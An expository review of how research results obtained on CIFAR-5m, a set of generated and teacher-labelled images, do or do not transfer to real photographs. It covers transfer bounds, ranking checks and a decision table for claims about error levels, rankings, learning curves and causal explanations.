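The unclear images distort relative differences more than absolute ones. If the two networks have error rates of 10% and 8%, the first seems to make 25% more mistakes. But the unclear images account for 5 points of each rate. Excluding those errors leaves 5 and 3 points, so the first network makes 67% more mistakes on the remaining images.

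Soft-error can completely hide a difference between networks. If images are labelled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, with no way to predict which, the Ideal World and Real World networks can have the same soft-error even though their error rates are 40% and 48%. If a tenth of the test set were like this, soft-error would hide a 0.8-point difference in ordinary error. Networks can therefore match in soft-error more easily on a set with ambiguous labels.

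When the labels are random, there is nothing to learn, so both networks do no better than guessing and the bootstrap error is zero. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their framework covers this extreme case. A small bootstrap error therefore means little unless the networks have learned something, as they clearly have on CIFAR-5m.

Two networks can also have equal error rates but disagree on individual images. If each network is wrong on 4% of the test set where the other is right, the bootstrap error is zero, but the networks give different answers on at least 8% of the test set.

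A bigger problem is that the CIFAR-5m test set shrinks differences between networks by more than unclear images can easily explain. If a tenth of its images were too unclear to separate the networks, the WideResNet's 2.2-point lead over the ResNet18 should fall only to about 2.0 points, but it falls to 0.9. Whatever causes this could also shrink the difference between the two worlds. Testing both networks on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs would help find out, and it requires no new training.

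### Batch size and feature learning

Most later researchers have used CIFAR-5m to train networks in a single pass, often called online learning. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so experiments that repeat a small dataset 100 times may be a poor guide to them. Because every batch in a single pass is new to the network, the network's loss on a batch before the update shows how well it does on unseen generated images.

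Vyas and colleagues used generated images to study the noise in training. Each training step uses a small batch of data, so it only approximates the step that the whole distribution would give, and smaller batches make the steps noisier. Many researchers think this noise helps networks find solutions that generalise better. Consistent with this, when Vyas and colleagues reused data, runs with small batches often ended with a lower loss. With fresh data, that advantage disappeared, and larger batches were consistently better after the same number of steps.

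Vyas and colleagues then asked whether the noise from small batches changes what a network learns or only makes learning less efficient. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m with batches of 512 images and another with batches of 32, then switched the second to 512 after 1,500 steps. Its loss quickly dropped to the first network's level. At equal loss, its predictions were also about as close to the first network's as those of another network trained with large batches throughout. The GPT-2 model behaved similarly on web text. These experiments need fresh data and predictable labels, but the generated images don't have to match CIFAR-10 closely. Their description of the CIFAR-5m runs doesn't specify which test images they used.

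In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of γ, a number by which they divide a network's output. When γ is small, tiny changes to the parameters are enough to change the output, so the network's internal features barely change during training. When γ is large, the parameters have to move much further and the network learns new features.

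They found that the best learning rate grows as γ² when γ is small and as γ^(2/L) when it is large, where L is the number of layers. For a four-layer network, raising γ a hundredfold means multiplying the learning rate by 10,000 in the first case and by 10 in the second. A toy network with a single repeated weight w and one training example gives the same rule. Its loss is

½ · [(w^L − 1)/γ − 1]²

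The highest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the curvature of this loss at its minimum. The curvature is L²/γ² for small γ and about L² · γ^(−2/L) for large γ. The derivation doesn't use images, so the rule probably doesn't depend on the generator.

Atanasov and colleagues used a different test set from the one in the Deep Bootstrap experiments. They trained on all six million generated images, including the million that Nakkiran and colleagues had set aside, and tested on CIFAR-10's photographs. Their accuracy figures therefore reflect the accuracy lost by training on generated images. This could affect the finding that accuracy improves with γ and then levels off, because the generated training images may limit how accurate any network can become on photographs. That limit can't fully explain the levelling off, because raising γ beyond a certain point also stopped making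 the loss on CIFAR-5m itself improve faster.

They also trained on randomly altered CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet photographs instead of fresh images, and on a million generated handwritten digits. They found consistent behaviour across their tasks and architectures. An earlier study with repeated data found that a large γ makes networks worse, so this conclusion may depend more on whether the data repeat than on whether they are real.

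### Predicting the next pixel

Two groups have used CIFAR-5m without the teacher's labels, training networks to predict the next pixel in each image, as a language model predicts the next word. Faults in the generator may matter more for this task than for classification, because the network has to model every detail, not only those that distinguish a cat from a dog.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on greyscale versions of the images. They trained each model for the length that makes the best use of its computing budget and then rescaled its loss curve:

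ℓ(x) = (loss after a fraction x of training − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

L₀ is an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. After rescaling, the curves for all model sizes fell on top of one another. When the learning rate declined to zero, the rescaled curves of different models were closer together than the unscaled curves of a single model trained with different random seeds.

The explanation relies on the usual form of scaling laws. Suppose the loss of a model with p parameters after training on t pixels is L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), leaving out constant factors. For a fixed amount of computation, the best training length satisfies μ · t^(−μ) = ν · p^(−ν). Substituting this into the rescaled loss gives

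ℓ(x) = (r · x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1), with r = ν/μ

The model size p cancels out, so all sizes share one curve. Qiu and colleagues found that this form fits their CIFAR-5m losses well when the learning rate is constant. The generator may well affect L₀, μ and ν, so photographs could have a differently shaped curve. But the curves for different model sizes should still coincide for any data that follow this kind of law. They also coincided for chess games and an artificial regression task, though the study did not include photographs.

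CIFAR-5m contains about 5 billion pixels in greyscale, but training most of the models required more than that. Qiu and colleagues therefore used images more than once, but saw no significant difference between training and test loss.

Nikolaou and colleagues reused the next-pixel task to study why larger models reach a lower loss. A network learns strong patterns quickly, because many examples push its parameters in the same direction, and weak patterns slowly. Their measure, spectral position, is near 1 when strong patterns drive the improvement and near 0 when weak ones do. It fell by orders of magnitude during training and reached lower values in larger models, which suggests that they can learn from patterns too weak for smaller models.

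Such weak patterns are likely to be in an image's fine detail, where a generator may also leave artefacts. Some of what the largest models learn late in training could therefore be specific to the generator. Nikolaou and colleagues saw the same decline in vision transformers that classify CIFAR-5m images, a task that uses the teacher's labels, and in language models trained on SimpleStories, a set of machine-written short stories. The overall decline is thus not specific to one generator, but a run on photographs would still be useful.

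### Learning rates and optimisers

In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) derive how the learning rate should change during training in a simplified model. Two exponents, a and b, describe the task. The k-th strongest feature in the data has strength proportional to k^(−b), and its contribution to the target is proportional to k^(−a).

If a is larger than b, the task is in the "easy phase". The best learning rate then declines throughout training, and its starting value should be lower for longer runs, in proportion to T^(b/a − 1) for a run of T steps. With a = 3.5 and b = 2, a run ten times as long should start at about 37% of the shorter run's starting rate. If b is larger than a, the task is in the "hard phase". The learning rate should then stay at its highest stable value for most of the run and fall near the end, and its starting value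 doesn't depend on the length of the run.

A ResNet trained on CIFAR-5m behaved as in the hard phase, and GPT-style models trained on web text behaved as in the easy phase. These results suggest that both phases occur in practice, but they don't show that image classification in general belongs to the hard phase. The experiments also differed in network and optimiser, and only the image experiment used generated data.

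This finding also depends on the generator more than most others here do. The phase depends on how quickly feature strength declines, and a generator that gets fine detail wrong or leaves out rare images could change that rate. If a and b are close for CIFAR-10, a small change could move the task from one phase to the other. Bordelon and Mori report the loss of single-pass runs, presumably on CIFAR-5m images.

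In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) chose CIFAR-5m because training on it in a single pass let them study optimisation separately from generalisation. They looked for a rule for adjusting Muon, a recent optimiser, when the batch size increases. They tested 648 rules with a ResNet on CIFAR-5m and 216 with a language model.

On CIFAR-5m, multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size worked well, giving a loss within 0.006 of that from retuning every setting. Under this rule, a batch 16 times as large gets a learning rate four times as high. For the language model, the best rule kept the learning rate fixed and raised the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, but on CIFAR-5m that rule was no better than changing nothing.

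Dang and colleagues conclude that no single rule works consistently across settings. One task on which the language model's rule fails is enough to support this, and CIFAR-5m is such a task whether or not it resembles CIFAR-10. Recommending the square-root rule for photographs would require more evidence. The finding in the paper's title, that the ranking of optimisers changes with batch size, comes from the language models alone.

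### Feedback loops and a check on CINIC-10

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when a model's predictions end up in its future training data. For example, people might post photographs online with tags from a model, and the developers might later collect them to train the next version. In each round, the training set gains m human-labelled examples and k examples labelled by the latest model.

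They prove that a bias in the predictions need not grow without limit. If training a new model adds at most δ to the bias in its training data, the total increase never exceeds

((m + k) / m) · δ

With one human label for every four from the model, the limit is 5δ. Most importantly, δ must be small, which it is if the model predicts labels in the same proportions as in its training data.

Experiments of this kind need new images from the same source in every round, and CIFAR-5m provides them. Taori and Hashimoto gave the classes unequal sizes and found that the feedback was stable, as their theory predicts. In their experiment, the teacher's labels stand in for human labels.

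That substitution matters more here than in the studies of optimisers. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the danger with pictures of hospital workers who could equally be doctors or nurses. If two thirds of these pictures in the training data have the label "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely answer will label them all "nurse", which increases the bias. This argument depends on similar images having different labels. CIFAR-5m may have less of this ambiguity than a real dataset, because each label is presumably the teacher's top class.

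Taori and Hashimoto therefore had good reason to include a check on CINIC-10, a larger set of real images with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The check tests the generator and the teacher together because it replaces both the generated images and the teacher's labels.

The table lists what each later study needs from CIFAR-5m and which other data it used.

| Study | Task on CIFAR-5m | Uses the teacher's labels | Other data |
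|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Classification | Yes | ImageNet photographs, web text |
| Atanasov and colleagues | Classification | Yes | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet photographs, generated digits |
| Qiu and colleagues | Next pixel | No | Chess games, artificial regression task |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Next pixel, some classification | Only for classification | Machine-written stories |
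| Bordelon and Mori | Classification | Yes | Web text |
| Dang and colleagues | Classification | Yes | Web text |
| Taori and Hashimoto | Classification with feedback | Yes | CINIC-10 photographs, other image and text tasks |

Only three of the seven studies list photographs among their other data. A second experiment on text is good evidence when it gives the same result, as it did for Vyas and colleagues, because a fault in an image generator can't explain a pattern in web text. When the results differ, as they did for Bordelon and Mori and for Dang and colleagues, the comparison can't show whether the generated images or one of the many other differences between the tasks caused it.

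## Deciding which conclusions carry over to real images

Most studies that train on CIFAR-5m never repeat the experiment on photographs, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the result would hold there. That depends on which of four kinds of claim the study makes:

- An error level, such as "a ResNet18 gets 11% of images wrong".
- A ranking, such as "the WideResNet beats the ResNet18".
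- The shape of a learning curve, such as how quickly the error falls as the training set grows.
- A causal explanation, such as "this network does better because it learns faster from fresh images".

*Synthetic Data* (2022) separates the first two for organisations that can't share their real data. Some analysts train a model on synthetic data and then use that model, so its estimated accuracy has to be right. Others use synthetic data only to choose a model, which they then train on real data, so only the ranking has to be right. Getting one right doesn't guarantee getting the other right. For example, estimated error rates within 1 point of the true rates can still put two models in the wrong order if their true rates are half a point apart.

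### When good results on generated images guarantee good results on real ones

Odunlami and colleagues worked out when a two-class classifier trained on generated data must also do well on real data. Real images come from a distribution P and generated ones from Q, and any given image has the same label probabilities under both.

Suppose first that the generator can make every kind of real image, though it makes some of them too rarely. The density ratio at an image is its density under P divided by its density under Q. If this ratio is never above M, and a perfect classifier is possible, then

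error on real images ≤ M · error on generated images

For example, suppose the generated images are spread evenly over a disc, and the real ones evenly over a ring inside it that covers a quarter of the disc's area. The density in the ring is four times as high under P as under Q, so M = 4. A classifier with 1% error on the generated images would have at most 4% error on the real ones, and would reach 4% if all its mistakes were inside the ring.

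The theorem also gives an upper bound on the excess error (the error above the lowest possible) that depends on the number of training examples, n. If the network can represent the labelling rule exactly, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), whether the training data are real or generated. If the density ratio has no maximum but its average square under Q is finite, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples instead of 16. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't prove that the learning curves for real and generated data have the same shape.

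Odunlami and colleagues trained 100 small networks on the disc and 100 on the ring. Both groups learned at a similar speed, but with small training sets the networks trained on the disc varied much more, because few of their examples happened to fall inside the ring.

The guarantee fails if the generator never makes some real images. Suppose each image is a single number, and the task is to say whether it is positive or negative. The generated numbers are nonzero multiples of 0.001, and each real number is 0.0005 higher than a generated one. A classifier could be right on every multiple of 0.001 and wrong on everything else, so it would make no errors on generated numbers but get every real number wrong. Generating more data wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would shrinking the 0.0005 difference.

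If the generator misses only part of the real distribution, error on generated images can mislead only about that part. For example, if it never produces images like 5% of the real ones, a classifier could get that entire 5% wrong without raising its error on generated images.

Smoothness restores a guarantee. Let a classifier's score be positive for one class and negative for the other, and suppose it can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. If the score at a generated image is 2, it can't change sign within a distance of 2/10 = 0.2. The true labelling rule has a similar safe distance, and the smaller of the two is the image's reach. A real image within reach of a correctly classified generated image gets the best possible answer, so

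excess error on real images ≤ share of real images beyond the reach of every correctly classified generated image

The strange classifier for numbers isn't smooth, because it reverses its answer every 0.0005. Adversarial attacks show that ordinary image classifiers aren't very smooth either, so most generated images probably have a short reach, and the bound is probably weak.

Robustness, measured as a distance, transfers more easily than accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues use the size of the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier wrong, averaged over all images. If real and generated data have the same class proportions, this average differs between them by at most their conditional Wasserstein distance, which is how far images must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other within each class. This bound needs no smoothness condition because moving an image by 0.1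 changes its distance to the nearest mistake by at most 0.1, even though the same move can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) gives a different bound, which depends on how differently the model itself responds to real and generated examples from the same region of the data, and on how steady its outputs are within each region. Two images may differ in ways that a detector could pick up but that don't affect the classifier's output. This may help explain why ordinary networks transfer better than the worst case suggests, though checking it for a particular network still requires real images.

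### How a teacher changes the guarantee

Using a teacher model to label generated images can break the assumption that they share a labelling rule with real images. People labelled CIFAR-10, while BiT labelled CIFAR-5m, and BiT is wrong on 1.5% of real test images. A network trained on unlimited BiT-labelled images with perfect coverage would learn BiT's rule exactly and make the same errors on real images.

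The disc-and-ring argument needs only one extra term to allow for this. A network is wrong on a photograph only if it disagrees with the teacher or the teacher is wrong, so

error on real images ≤ M · error on generated images + teacher's error on real images

For the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-5m, even M = 1 gives a limit of 10.6% + 1.5% = 12.1%, and the network's measured error on photographs is below that, at 11.0%. The published error rates are therefore consistent with perfect coverage, but they don't show that coverage is good, since a classifier can do well on images its training set didn't cover.

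### Worst-case and ordinary classifiers

Odunlami and colleagues tested whether modern generators cover real images, using 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each photograph, and the generators used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole set. HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 images because it needs a lot of compute, which brought the total to 32,200.

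A large pre-trained network distinguished the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly. A perfect detector exists if and only if two distributions don't overlap, so this result suggests that real and generated images barely overlap, even when they show the same things. This is strong evidence but not proof, since the detector still made some mistakes and the sample was finite.

To get a classifier with errors as low as 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones, Odunlami and colleagues deliberately trained it on a mix of correctly labeled generated images and real images with reversed labels. If the two kinds of image overlapped substantially, the labels would conflict and no network could fit both. The researchers say that a classifier like this one would almost certainly never arise in normal training.

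They also trained 90 ordinary architectures from 14 families, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks, on generated images alone. For each generator, a network's error on generated test images was strongly correlated with its error on real ones. For Qwen-Image, r² reached 0.92, meaning that a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in real error.

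Where the generated data lie can matter as much as whether they overlap with the real data. In a simpler experiment, the researchers gradually moved a disc of training points away from the real points. When the disc moved across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training set and accuracy fell to chance. At one intermediate position, the best networks still had the highest possible accuracy while the worst were already at chance. Moving the disc along the boundary reduced accuracy much less, because both classes remained in the training set.

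Because error on generated images can mislead, Odunlami and colleagues recommend real data for validation and for choosing between models.

### Predicting real accuracy from generated test images

Generated images can also be used only for testing. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on real images and used the classifiers' accuracy on GAN images to predict their accuracy on real test images. They trained the GAN on the same training set as the classifiers and labeled each generated image with the class given to the GAN as input.

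They report two measures of success. R² here shows how well the accuracy on GAN images, taken directly as the prediction, matches the real accuracy. Kendall's τ compares the rankings:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

| Dataset | R² | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.804 | 0.851 | About 7% |
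| Tiny ImageNet | 0.918 | 0.803 | About 10% |

The predicted levels explained more of the variation on Tiny ImageNet, but the ranking was better on CIFAR-10. Levels and rankings therefore need separate checks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on six tasks from a 2020 competition to predict how well networks generalise. It beat the competition's top three teams on four of them. They left out the competition's remaining two tasks, which had small training sets with uneven classes, because the GAN needed too much adjustment to work on them.

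CIFAR-5m predicts error levels poorly compared with the GAN, since the ResNet18 trained on photographs makes almost twice as many errors on CIFAR-5m as on real test images. The GAN may do better partly because it takes the class as an input.

One of the experiments shows that a generated test set can be unreliable for a whole group of models. The researchers compared 324 CIFAR-100 classifiers, half of them trained with random crops and flips. When the GAN's own training applied crops and flips only to the real images, its images gave misleading accuracies for the classifiers trained without crops and flips, while the other half were relatively unaffected. The problem disappeared when the GAN trained without crops and flips, or with a method that altered real and generated images alike. A comparison of training with and without crops could therefore mislead because of how the generator was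 trained.

### Rankings of closely matched models

Most research compares models with similar accuracy, which are harder to rank than a good model and a bad one. Suppose the real error rates of the 90 architectures had a standard deviation of 5 points. With r² = 0.92, the typical prediction error would be √0.08 × 5 ≈ 1.4 points. That is small enough to separate models with 10% and 20% error, but not models with 10.0% and 10.5%. Among top models whose predicted error rates had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same prediction error would reduce r² to about a third.

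Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, studied tables of data about people instead of images. They compared the error of eight standard classifiers on generated data with their true error, which they measured on a large real set, for each of three datasets.

OSYN is a proposed method for setting a lower limit on the true error. It takes 500 real labelled examples and selects generated examples near each one, favouring those on which the model's loss is high but similar to its loss on the real example. If the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, the selection score is zero for every generated example near a real one that the model gets right. The estimate therefore comes largely from the model's mistakes on real examples, and the generated data mainly affect how much each mistake counts.

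Spearman's rank correlation shows how well each estimate ranks the classifiers:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI* (2023) uses the same measure to compare models trained on synthetic data with models trained on real data. Applying it to the error rates that Hoang Thanh and colleagues published gives the following results.

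| Dataset | True error rates | ρ using all generated data | ρ using OSYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDIT | 17.4% to 27.2% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ADULT | 13.4% to 22.0% | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| BANK | 9.4% to 11.7% | 0.05 | 0.67 |

On BANK, where the models' true error rates are closest together, the generated data are almost useless for ranking them. The decision tree has the lowest true error but the highest error on generated data. The BANK generator also seems to be worse, with error rates on its data 8 to 15 points too high, so the closeness of the models may not be the only reason. On ADULT, the generated data made some models look better than they were and others worse, so subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't help.

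OSYN ranked the models better on all three datasets, which shows how valuable a few hundred real examples can be. However, the test favored OSYN because the generator was trained on the same large set used to measure the true error rates. OSYN's results on image classifiers could be quite different.

A wrong ranking sometimes does little harm. *Synthics* (2026) used artificial datasets resembling physics data to choose among 20 model configurations. The chosen configuration was on average only the sixth best on real data, but it lost little accuracy because many of the top configurations performed almost equally well. Such a ranking is adequate for picking a good model but not for supporting a paper's claim that one configuration beats another.

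A researcher who ranks networks on CIFAR-5m usually trains and tests them on generated images, but wants to know their order after training and testing on real ones. Most of these studies test the effect of changing either the training images or the test images, but not both. Zhang and colleagues changed only the test images, and Odunlami and colleagues trained all 90 networks on generated images.

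*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) compares training on real CIFAR-10 images with training on generated ones. Its generator was trained with a method that limits how much it can reveal about any one photograph. The researchers first checked that models trained on generated images ranked similarly on real and generated test images. They then trained each model separately on 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and concluded that training settings chosen on generated images can carry over to real ones. CIFAR-5m needs the same test with many architectures. The 500 small random networks from the Deep Bootstrap paper would be a good place to start, because they already have CIFAR-5m results.

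### CIFAR-10.1 as a yardstick

New photographs can also raise error rates by several points. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a second test set, now called CIFAR-10.1, from about 2,000 unused photographs in 80 Million Tiny Images. They found the search keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and used the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords matters because the classes have odd contents, and the most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher selected images by following the original labelling instructions, and another removed unclear ones.

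They then tested 30 existing classifiers, including a WideResNet28-10 with cutout, the same design as in the CIFAR-5m comparison.

| Change | Error on original CIFAR-10 test | Error after the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on CIFAR-10.1 | 3.0% | 8.0% | 5.0 points |
| Test on CIFAR-5m | 3.2% | 9.1% | 5.9 points |
| Train on CIFAR-5m, test on CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 8.8% | 5.6 points |

Replacing the test photographs with new, carefully matched ones raised the error almost as much as either use of generated images. For weaker networks, the new photographs can be harder than CIFAR-5m. Another WideResNet in the study went from 5.0% to 11.5% error on the new photographs, while the ResNet18 in the CIFAR-5m comparison went from 5.0% to 9.6%.

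Error rates are therefore sensitive to image selection even when every image is real. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a later study by the same group, almost exactly restored the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest of its new photographs. An 11.0% error rate after training on CIFAR-5m shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the error after training on real images, but a gap of this size doesn't prove that CIFAR-5m is useless for research.

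The rankings on CIFAR-10.1 were much more stable than the levels. The later study found that a straight line predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs well:

new accuracy = 1.69 · original accuracy − 72.7%

The few changes in order were mostly among models with nearly equal accuracy. One with 96.6% on the original test fell four places, and one with 96.9% rose three. Some of this is probably chance, since with 2,000 images the 95% confidence intervals for the best models are about ±1.2 points.

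A small improvement on the original test could also be larger on the new one. Adding cutout to a Shake-Shake network, one of the best designs at the time, raised its accuracy by only 0.12 points on the original test but by about 1.5 points on the new one. CIFAR-5m shrinks such differences, so it could easily hide an improvement like this.

CIFAR-10.1 shows that model rankings can hold despite a 5-point accuracy gap, but this doesn't establish that they hold on CIFAR-5m. The evidence for CIFAR-10.1 is 30 models whose accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 fall close to a line, while the published CIFAR-5m comparison has only two models. Any two points lie on a line, so we can't tell from them how far a third model would fall from it.

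### Learning curves

A generated set that ranks models correctly may still give the wrong shape for a learning curve. Suppose the error on real images is 20%, 10% and 5% as the training set size n quadruples each time, so the error is proportional to n^(−0.5). Now suppose a generated set has the same pattern, plus 5 points of error from labels that no student can predict. Its error rates are 25%, 15% and 10%. A power law fitted to each step would have an exponent of about −0.37 for the first and −0.29 for the second. The network learns equally well from both sets, but more data seems to reduce the error more slowly on the generated set, and the benefit seems to weaken with each step.

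Subtracting an estimate of the lowest reachable error would fix this example. It wouldn't help if the generator produces too few rare images, because the network would then have less to learn late in training, changing the shape of the curve.

The best check is to train on photographs and on generated images, using training sets of several sizes up to 50,000 images, and compare the learning curves. CINIC-10 could extend the comparison to more photographs, though its images are harder to classify. For larger sets, the best available evidence that a conclusion carries over is a curve that keeps its shape when the researcher changes the generator or the labels.

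Some features of a curve are easier to test. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-5m and cut the learning rate tenfold after one third of the run and again after two thirds. Test error dropped after each cut whether the images were reused or fresh, so the cuts seem to help the network learn the task as a whole and not just its particular training images. Anyone can repeat the part with reused images on CIFAR-10 itself. If the drops there were much larger or smaller, the generated images would be a doubtful guide to what learning-rate cuts do on real ones.

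### Causal explanations

Explanations are harder to check because two things can occur together without one causing the other. Nakkiran and colleagues write that convolutional networks such as D-CONV beat fully connected ones such as D-FC "because" (their quotation marks) they learn faster from fresh images. Convolution may suit images, and so cause both the faster learning and the better final result.

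Testing the explanation requires changing how fast a network learns from fresh images and as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the result with reused images should change too. Adjusting the learning rate does this to some extent, and the two results changed together across the three learning rates in the CIFAR-5m experiments. A single clear case of a network learning faster from fresh images but doing no better on reused ones before fitting them would count strongly against the explanation.

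The key comparison should also work on photographs, and CIFAR-10 has enough for a small version. A researcher could train D-CONV and D-FC for ten passes over 5,000 photographs and compare them with copies that see all 50,000 once. The difference between reused and fresh data tends to be larger with small training sets, so a moderate disagreement wouldn't be conclusive. If D-FC learned faster than D-CONV from fresh photographs but still did worse with reused ones, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

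An explanation also gains support when it predicts something about real data that it wasn't designed to fit. If learning speed on fresh images determines performance on reused ones, the same architectures should do well on small datasets that they can memorise and on huge ones that they can't. Nakkiran and colleagues note that ResNet-101 is competitive on both 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a billion Instagram images. This example covers only one architecture and was already known, but it involves no generated images. Their two-way task with real photographs, ImageNet-DogBird, adds some direct support.

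### A decision table

The table lists the checks for each kind of claim and applies them to one case from CIFAR-5m.

| Kind of claim | Checks to run | Result that would undermine it | CIFAR-5m case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error level | Train the same network on real and on generated images, and test both on photographs | The two error rates differ by more than the claim allows | A ResNet18 has 11.0% error after generated training and 5.0% after real training, so the level doesn't carry over. |
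| Ranking | Train many models on each source, including closely matched ones, with several runs each | Models change places by more than the variation between runs, or one type of model is consistently misjudged | The WideResNet with cutout beats the ResNet18 for every combination of training and test images. This pair keeps its order, but other pairs need testing. |
| Shape of a learning curve | Compare the curves at equal sizes up to 50,000 images, then change the generator or the labels at larger sizes | The exponent differs after subtracting the lowest reachable error, or the curves bend in different places | Cutting the learning rate lowers a ResNet18's error with both reused and fresh generated images. Training on reused photographs would test half of this. |
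| Causal explanation | Change the proposed cause and little else, then repeat the main comparison on photographs | The effect stays the same when the cause changes, or appears only with generated images | D-CONV learns faster than D-FC and also does better with reused images. This fits the explanation, but convolution could cause both. |
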